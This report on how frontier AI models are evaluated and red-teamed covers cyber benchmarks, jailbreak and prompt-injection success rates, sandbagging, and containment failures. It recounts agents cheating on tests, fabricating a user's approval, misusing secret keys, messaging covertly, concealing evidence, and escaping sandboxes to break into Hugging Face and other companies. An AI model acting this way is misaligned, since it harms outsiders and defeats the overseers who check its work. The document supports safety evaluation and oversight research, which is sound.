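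The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are several generations newer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. By contrast, Anthropic thinks the automated tests it uses for biology may miss the danger from general improvements that make all biological research more productive.

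Developers also release models far too often to run such a trial before each one. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months later.

### How well can models exploit software flaws?

Cybersecurity tests can be much more realistic, because testers can give a model real software with real flaws and check automatically whether it broke in. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

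Each task starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack, which it proves by retrieving a secret it could reach only by running unauthorized code. An AI judge checks whether the model used the assigned flaw or found another way in. When two of the researchers reviewed 58 of these cases themselves, one AI judge agreed with them in all 58 and the other in 56.

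| Model | Retrieved the secret | Used the assigned flaw | Still worked with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The main scores are 157 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, or about 17% and 13% of the tasks. These scores leave out attacks that succeeded by a different route from the one first planned, though a real attacker would not care which route worked. Counting those attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks, a quarter of the total. However, Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences that most real systems use. When they switched these back on and repeated the tasks, only 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 attacks still worked.

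The time limit also affected the score. Given six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The researchers gave each model one attempt per task, but a determined attacker could make many. Nobody knows the highest possible score either, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

GPT-5.5's results show why testers reduce safeguards. The model solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's normal filters off, but the filters blocked every attempt when they were on. The first result measures what the model can do, and the second measures how well the filters work against someone who makes no effort to get around them.

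Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. It often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped, spending an average of about 14 minutes per task compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The low score may therefore reflect a lack of persistence as much as a lack of skill, and better instructions might make the model persist longer.

These results date from May 2026, and the best models have improved since, so the score of 157 is probably too low for today's best models. In July, Anthropic added ExploitGym to its own tests for Claude Opus 5. It found Opus 5 substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though better than its predecessor at finding them. In September, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitGym, and Anthropic called its cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it had released.

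ExploitGym covers only part of an attack. The model doesn't have to find the flaw or move through a company's network undetected, and the benchmark leaves out Windows and phones. But in July, OpenAI's models went well beyond the exercise by breaking into Hugging Face during ExploitGym runs.

### Can a test show whether AI is speeding up AI research?

Automated AI research is harder to test because Anthropic's threshold concerns the work of a whole company. The threshold depends on whether models could replace the company's researchers or have helped to double the pace of progress.

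Anthropic used to rely partly on short research tasks, but recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them, and it didn't run those tests for Mythos 5.1. In a newer test, CoBench, a model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood before engineers solved a problem, and has to find the cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have investigated the problems too briefly.

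On the question of replacement, Anthropic gives most weight to its employees' everyday experience with the model. Employees found that Mythos 5.1 stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. This evidence has the great advantage of coming from real work, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

METR reached a similar conclusion after testing Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and reviewing its scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it got frequent, objective feedback. But it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that AI research depends heavily on this sort of judgement, so the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate a project lasting several weeks.

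Measuring the pace of research is harder. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that overall progress sped up less than twofold, because faster coding doesn't help much if the researcher then has to wait for an experiment. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, question framing and other weaknesses, and judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

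METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations.

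Anthropic's position was less certain than its public statement suggested. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

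The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But a precise threshold is not much help if the best available measurement can't establish whether a company has crossed it.

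### What do 1,000 clean runs prove?

Even if a model never shows the dangerous behavior in 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be above zero. A short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

Let p be the chance of a failure in one run and n the number of independent runs. The chance of a clean run is 1 − p, so the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

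(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If testers see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses.

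The same arithmetic applies to someone trying to misuse the model. If an attack works 0.3% of the time, a person who tries it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who automates the attempts may therefore succeed even when the failure rate looks low to a tester.

Small tests are also likely to miss rare misconduct. The workarounds that Anthropic caught while monitoring Mythos 5.1's internal use appeared in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of finding none, and a test would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

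To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. That might be affordable for short questions that a program can grade, but long agent tasks cost much more. Wang and colleagues spent about $35 per ExploitGym task with GPT-5.5, and three million runs at that price would cost over $100 million. Falling prices will help, but developers keep giving their agents longer tasks.

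More runs don't solve every problem, because the 3/n limit assumes that each run is independent and resembles real use. A thousand slight variations on one question may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. Attackers also look for unusual inputs that testers missed. The limit therefore applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled.

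### When a test is too easy or the testers do too little

Developers lose a simple argument for safety once models have outgrown, or saturated, a test. While models did worse than human experts on virology questions, a developer could cite the gap as evidence that the models would be poor advisers. Mythos 5.1 now scores more than twice the experts' average, so Anthropic has to explain why the model still couldn't replace an expert. For this, it relies on specialists' judgements of the model's ideas and planning.

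Anthropic accepts that its automated biology tests are "necessary but not sufficient" for models of this class. It has commissioned harder ones, including an RNA design challenge that compares models with 57 people from the top of the field. But a new benchmark can become outdated within months, and expert judgement is slower and harder for others to check.

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, a score that is too low. Outside testers ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards could divert a flagged question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or pass the question to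 the older model. Neither choice would show what Fable 5 could have done without its safeguards.

Developers can give their own testers a version without those safeguards, but the testers still have to find the best instructions and tools in limited time. After release, millions of users will keep looking for better ones. Anthropic reports that better prompting and tools reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology, but that the gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This supports the company's conclusion if its testers were roughly as resourceful as the people it worries about.

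### Can a model recognise a test or cheat on it?

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the results less reliable, and the score would show little sign of it.

Testers check whether a model recognises a test mainly by reading its written reasoning for remarks about being tested or graded. The rate they calculate is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so a lack of suspicious remarks is less reassuring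 than it would be for a less capable model.

In June, METR could not get a reliable score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests. METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours.

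METR (2026) considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its score. On METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's ability.

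When a model cheats on a test, no scoring rule can determine whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting every such attempt as a failure probably underrates the model, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of working it out, although finding a well-hidden answer also takes skill. METR says the wording of its instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be part of the problem.

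METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The inference is reasonable, but an independent test should ideally not depend on the developer's figures or on progress continuing smoothly.

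OpenAI had given METR a less restricted version of Sol, access to the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents during internal use. In some of these incidents, Sol had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these attempts, since a company that catches them would probably catch something worse. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

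If METR detected much less misbehavior in a future model, it might become more worried, because the model could have become better at avoiding detection. The drop could also mean that training had worked. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't distinguish between these explanations, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

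## How are safeguards and agents attacked before release?

Red-teamers test the product as users will encounter it, with the safeguards that developers usually reduce for capability evaluations fully in place. The useful results are how often attackers get past the safeguards and how much work that takes.

Some attacks try to get past the refusals and filters that block misuse. Others try to mislead agents with hostile text in a web page or an email. Developers also examine how a model behaves in long tasks when nobody is attacking it.

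### Who does the attacking?

Anthropic uses its own staff, crowd workers and contracted specialists to attack its models, and it pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. Government institutes such as UK AISI attack models from several companies. Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated.

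Programs now carry out much of this testing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a helpful-only model acts as a human red-teamer would. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, sees when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A separate check determines whether the attack achieved its goal inside an isolated environment. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

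OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red for both training and testing, so a model may learn to resist GPT-Red and little else. For this reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that was not used in training.

### Refusals and filters against misuse

Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A critical jailbreak rates high on all four. Anthropic says it has no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the model could still have many less severe ones.

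The number of failures in the Trajectory Labs results depends heavily on how failure is defined. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model.

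Anthropic doesn't count these as failures of Fable 5.1, because the second model supplied the critical steps and the company expects weaker models to do about as well on their own. That may be right, and running the weaker model alone would test it. But a real attacker could also use more than one model, and four of the sessions ended with something that worked.

A third firm, Gray Swan, develops automated red-teaming tools. It tried to extract information with 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use (useful for both attack and defence). Its attacker got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

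OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs such tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. Its fixed set of prompts was also designed to break earlier models. For both reasons, an ordinary user would see far fewer failures.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 come mostly from plain requests in seven languages, with no special effort to trick the model. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and to 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer website. The 94.67% therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is more robust than the model that scored 91.5%.

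Developers also have to measure refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. On the website, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless but sensitive requests.

The same model refuses malicious requests less reliably when it has tools. With the additional safeguards off, it refused 90.3% of them as a coding agent and 85.7% when operating a computer.

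### Hostile instructions in web pages, files and messages

An attacker who hides instructions for agents in an email (prompt injection) can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to choose a target.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and model developers. It draws on public competitions in which people tried to make agents leak data, destroy files or spend money. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

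This is about as close to a fair comparison as the two system cards offer, and it favours Anthropic, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI tested a version with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its defences against prompt injection but kept its misuse classifiers, which sometimes passed the task to an older model.

The benchmark consists of attacks that people have already found. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, so it also uses attackers that adapt. Its results for Fable 5.1 vary enormously:

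| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | The same two figures with extra defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

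The coding figures come from a deliberately harsh test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. A real attacker seldom knows the target so well and might be detected after repeated attempts. The browsing test was easier in one respect, because it reused attacks that testers had written against an older model.

One cause of the high coding figures is that Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those may have been milder. This safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack, which testers would have missed if they had attacked only the new model.

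### What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 before restoring access blocks the jailbreak behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Suppose that exactly 1% of attempts get through. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

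1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% at 69 attempts. Blocking 99% of attempts therefore doesn't mean stopping 99% of attackers, but the safeguard is still worth having because it makes attackers work harder and gives the company time to notice them.

In practice, attack attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, operated a computer without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth attempt and been close to 100% long before the 200th. The attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

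A hypothetical example shows how far the two rates can diverge. Two agents each face 50 scenarios, with 100 attempts per scenario, and 2% of all attempts succeed against each agent. Against the first agent, every attempt has a 2% chance of success in any scenario, so an attacker who makes all 100 attempts in each can expect to succeed at least once in about 43 of the 50. The second agent fails on every attempt in one scenario and never in the other 49, so the attacker succeeds in only one scenario.

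Both agents have the same attack success rate per attempt, but a persistent attacker succeeds about 87% of the time against the first and 2% of the time against the second. The first agent is a worse choice for a company that expects determined attackers. The second has a fault that anyone who learns of it can exploit every time, though the fault should be easier to fix.

A system card should let readers see both how often a single attack attempt succeeds and how many scenarios an attacker can break with repeated attempts, because readers can't work out one rate from the other. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted hostile instructions 99.79% of the time in an internal test, averaged over individual queries. If each query is one attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts might succeed in 0.2% of scenarios if the failures are concentrated in the same ones, or 34% if they are spread evenly. Anthropic's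 coding test gives both rates, but readers can't compare its 31 broken scenarios out of 40 with OpenAI's average over queries.

### How does the model behave when nobody is attacking it?

An agent can also exceed its authority in trying to finish a task. Developers look for this with behavioural audits, in which they put the model into many awkward situations and search the transcripts for deception or unauthorised actions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them and used other models to help review more. Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

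In one simple test, Anthropic gave models a task on a computer that showed a login screen, but didn't give them a password. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain one in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with its environment in more serious ways.

Anthropic traced the habit to a small fraction of training tasks that had rewarded it. The company then checked all its computer-use training environments and found that around half encouraged or allowed such shortcuts. It removed those environments from future training runs, but too late for Mythos 5.1. Its earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts.

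In another case, found by monitoring employees' use, the model was trying to delete something, and a check required the user's explicit approval. The model fabricated a quotation in which the user gave permission.

OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also gave the models its rules on when to ask the user first, as it does by default, Astra's rate fell only slightly, to 3.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 8.0%.

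The company also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, using another model to simulate the software's responses. It flagged 34 of Astra's actions as ones that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's rate was only about one such action per 1,600 tasks, but rare failures add up over many tasks just as they do over repeated attacks. At that rate, a million tasks would produce more than 600 such actions, even without an attacker. OpenAI cautions that outside use may differ from its employees' work.

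Developers' own tests can miss problems that a different test finds. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets around some very hard hacking exercises. Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a UK AISI evaluation. UK AISI then built a simulation based on recent cases of this kind, in which the agent has failed at a hard exercise and finds that it has internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

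Clear instructions evidently help a lot. However, Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour. The same doubt applies to good results. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one test, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra wrote in two-fifths to half of the samples that it might be in a test, so Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence either way.

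Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and groups of agents. It also notes that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the recent break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Why are system cards so hard to compare?

There is no common rule for how much effort a red team must make. Hours, requests and attempts per scenario measure different things, and a large count can be misleading. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks may just be the same attack repeated.

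Testers' access also varies. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but hadn't been able to read Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. Anthropic now requires Gray Swan to keep its misuse classifiers on, and understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models in their public versions, with whatever protections those include.

A reader also can't tell from a total such as 74 hours why the testers stopped. The lack of a universal jailbreak would be quite reassuring if they had run out of ideas, but much less so if the contract had ended while they were making progress.

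Developers decide what to publish, sometimes within limits that others set. As an experiment, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment findings with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate but noted that it omitted two observations related to a sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that the observations came from outside partners, who would have to approve publishing them, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it did report.

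Even one company's cards may not be comparable with each other. Gray Swan found that some earlier results for Claude models "without thinking" came from runs in which the models had been reasoning. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after release, removing one comparison chart and adding a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

### Should every developer have to run the same tests?

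At present, a company that tests thoroughly may look worse than one that barely tests. Common minimums for these tests would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker, stop early and report an impressive percentage. They would also let a hospital or a bank compare two agents before giving either access to its systems.

The usual reply is that developers train their models to pass any fixed test. They may do so in good faith, since the purpose of a test is to find failures and fix them. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models do too well on them. Training on more examples doesn't guarantee a safer agent, and Zorz reports that training on more prompt injection attacks made agents easier to hijack.

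Gray Swan's two coding attackers are the best evidence for this objection. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, which made Opus 5 look much safer. On the same 40 scenarios, the newer, stronger attacker reversed that order, succeeding in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A regulator whose rule specified the older attacker would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone facing the newer one.

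But this argument counts against using a fixed set of attacks, not against a disclosure rule, which a model can't be trained to pass. Such a rule could require every developer to disclose the hours spent, the number of attempts, the testers' access, which safeguards were on, why testing stopped, and the success rate per attempt and per scenario. An outside body could supply fresh attacks for each round and keep them secret until the results were in. Gray Swan already refreshes its benchmark after new competitions, and Anthropic reports scores only for models that the competitors hadn't targeted.

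A minimum amount of effort would be harder to set. Some developers would treat it as a maximum, and a minimum measured in hours would soon mean little as automated attackers improve. A fixed number of attempts by the strongest attacker available at the time would stay useful for longer, though someone would have to decide which attacker is strongest.

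## How must a model be contained while it is being tested?

To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to let it try. They switch off the filters that would normally block an attack, give the model tools and leave it to work for hours, sometimes in thousands of copies at once. They then have to rely on containment to protect outsiders. Containment means the isolation, access limits and monitoring that keep a model from affecting anything outside the test. In 2026, it failed during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the models broke into the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part.

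Developers can reduce safeguards for a test and still keep a monitor that ends the run if the model leaves the test area. Such a monitor has little downside apart from occasional false alarms, because nothing the model does outside that area is part of the test. OpenAI already ran monitors on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

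### What should a test environment provide?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after that summer's incidents, has one of the fullest published lists of containment practices. Anthropic follows these practices itself and asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

By default, a cyber test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox so that the agent can't find and misuse them. This follows the general security principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

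Before the real test, testers should have the model try to break out of its sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the task has a solution, because agents that get stuck often look for another way to finish.

The prompt should state which targets and actions the test allows, and phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has made a mistake with the settings. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, the model may conclude that the internet it has found is fake. In UK AISI's simulation with Astra, an explicit prohibition nearly eliminated attacks on outside targets, which suggests that the wording matters a great deal.

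During the run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person.

Anthropic's list doesn't cover what happens after a failure. Reporting laws set deadlines for telling governments about some incidents, but testers also need to warn anyone the model may have harmed, since people can't replace stolen passwords if they don't know about the theft.

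### How did OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face?

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The company was testing the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that protect its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, the warning signs began two months earlier.

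In May, agents in training runs found a way to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both problems at around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI discovered that someone had taken control of the service. It revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant.

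Isolation failed again on 8 July, and the agents regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, 11 days after the isolation failure. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

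By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. This is a good reason to keep monitoring separate from systems that a model under test might reach.

OpenAI then checked whether its usual protections would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer from its coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. When OpenAI ran a new test with the setup and instructions from its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the reasoning monitors it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

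That last estimate may be slightly optimistic, since OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The bigger problem is that people had already received an alert in June and let the run continue. More monitoring would have produced more alerts, but someone would still have had to act on them.

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report syndicated in The Straits Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a further passage, in which the employees say that OpenAI added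 no security protocols. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The emails are strong evidence that executives knew of the concern, because the employees wrote them before anyone knew how the tests would turn out.

### What did the outside investigators find?

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the secret message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

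Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

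Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that read about the break-in on the board and called it "clearly unethical".

OpenAI asked the investigators to concentrate on 7 to 13 July and could redact non-public information from their report. They say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI and journalists.

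### Anthropic's four incidents

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

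An outside firm, Irregular, had built all four tests. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed at the time, although the seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic tried to notify the victims of the first three incidents on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. It reached two victims, neither of whom had detected the intrusion.

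In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it was unable to abort its task. A test environment should therefore let the model, as well as people, end the exercise.

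Anthropic first described the three incidents it had found as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. In September, Anthropic revised that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic concluded that its models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It found no sign that the models had coordinated, concealed evidence or pursued goals of their own.

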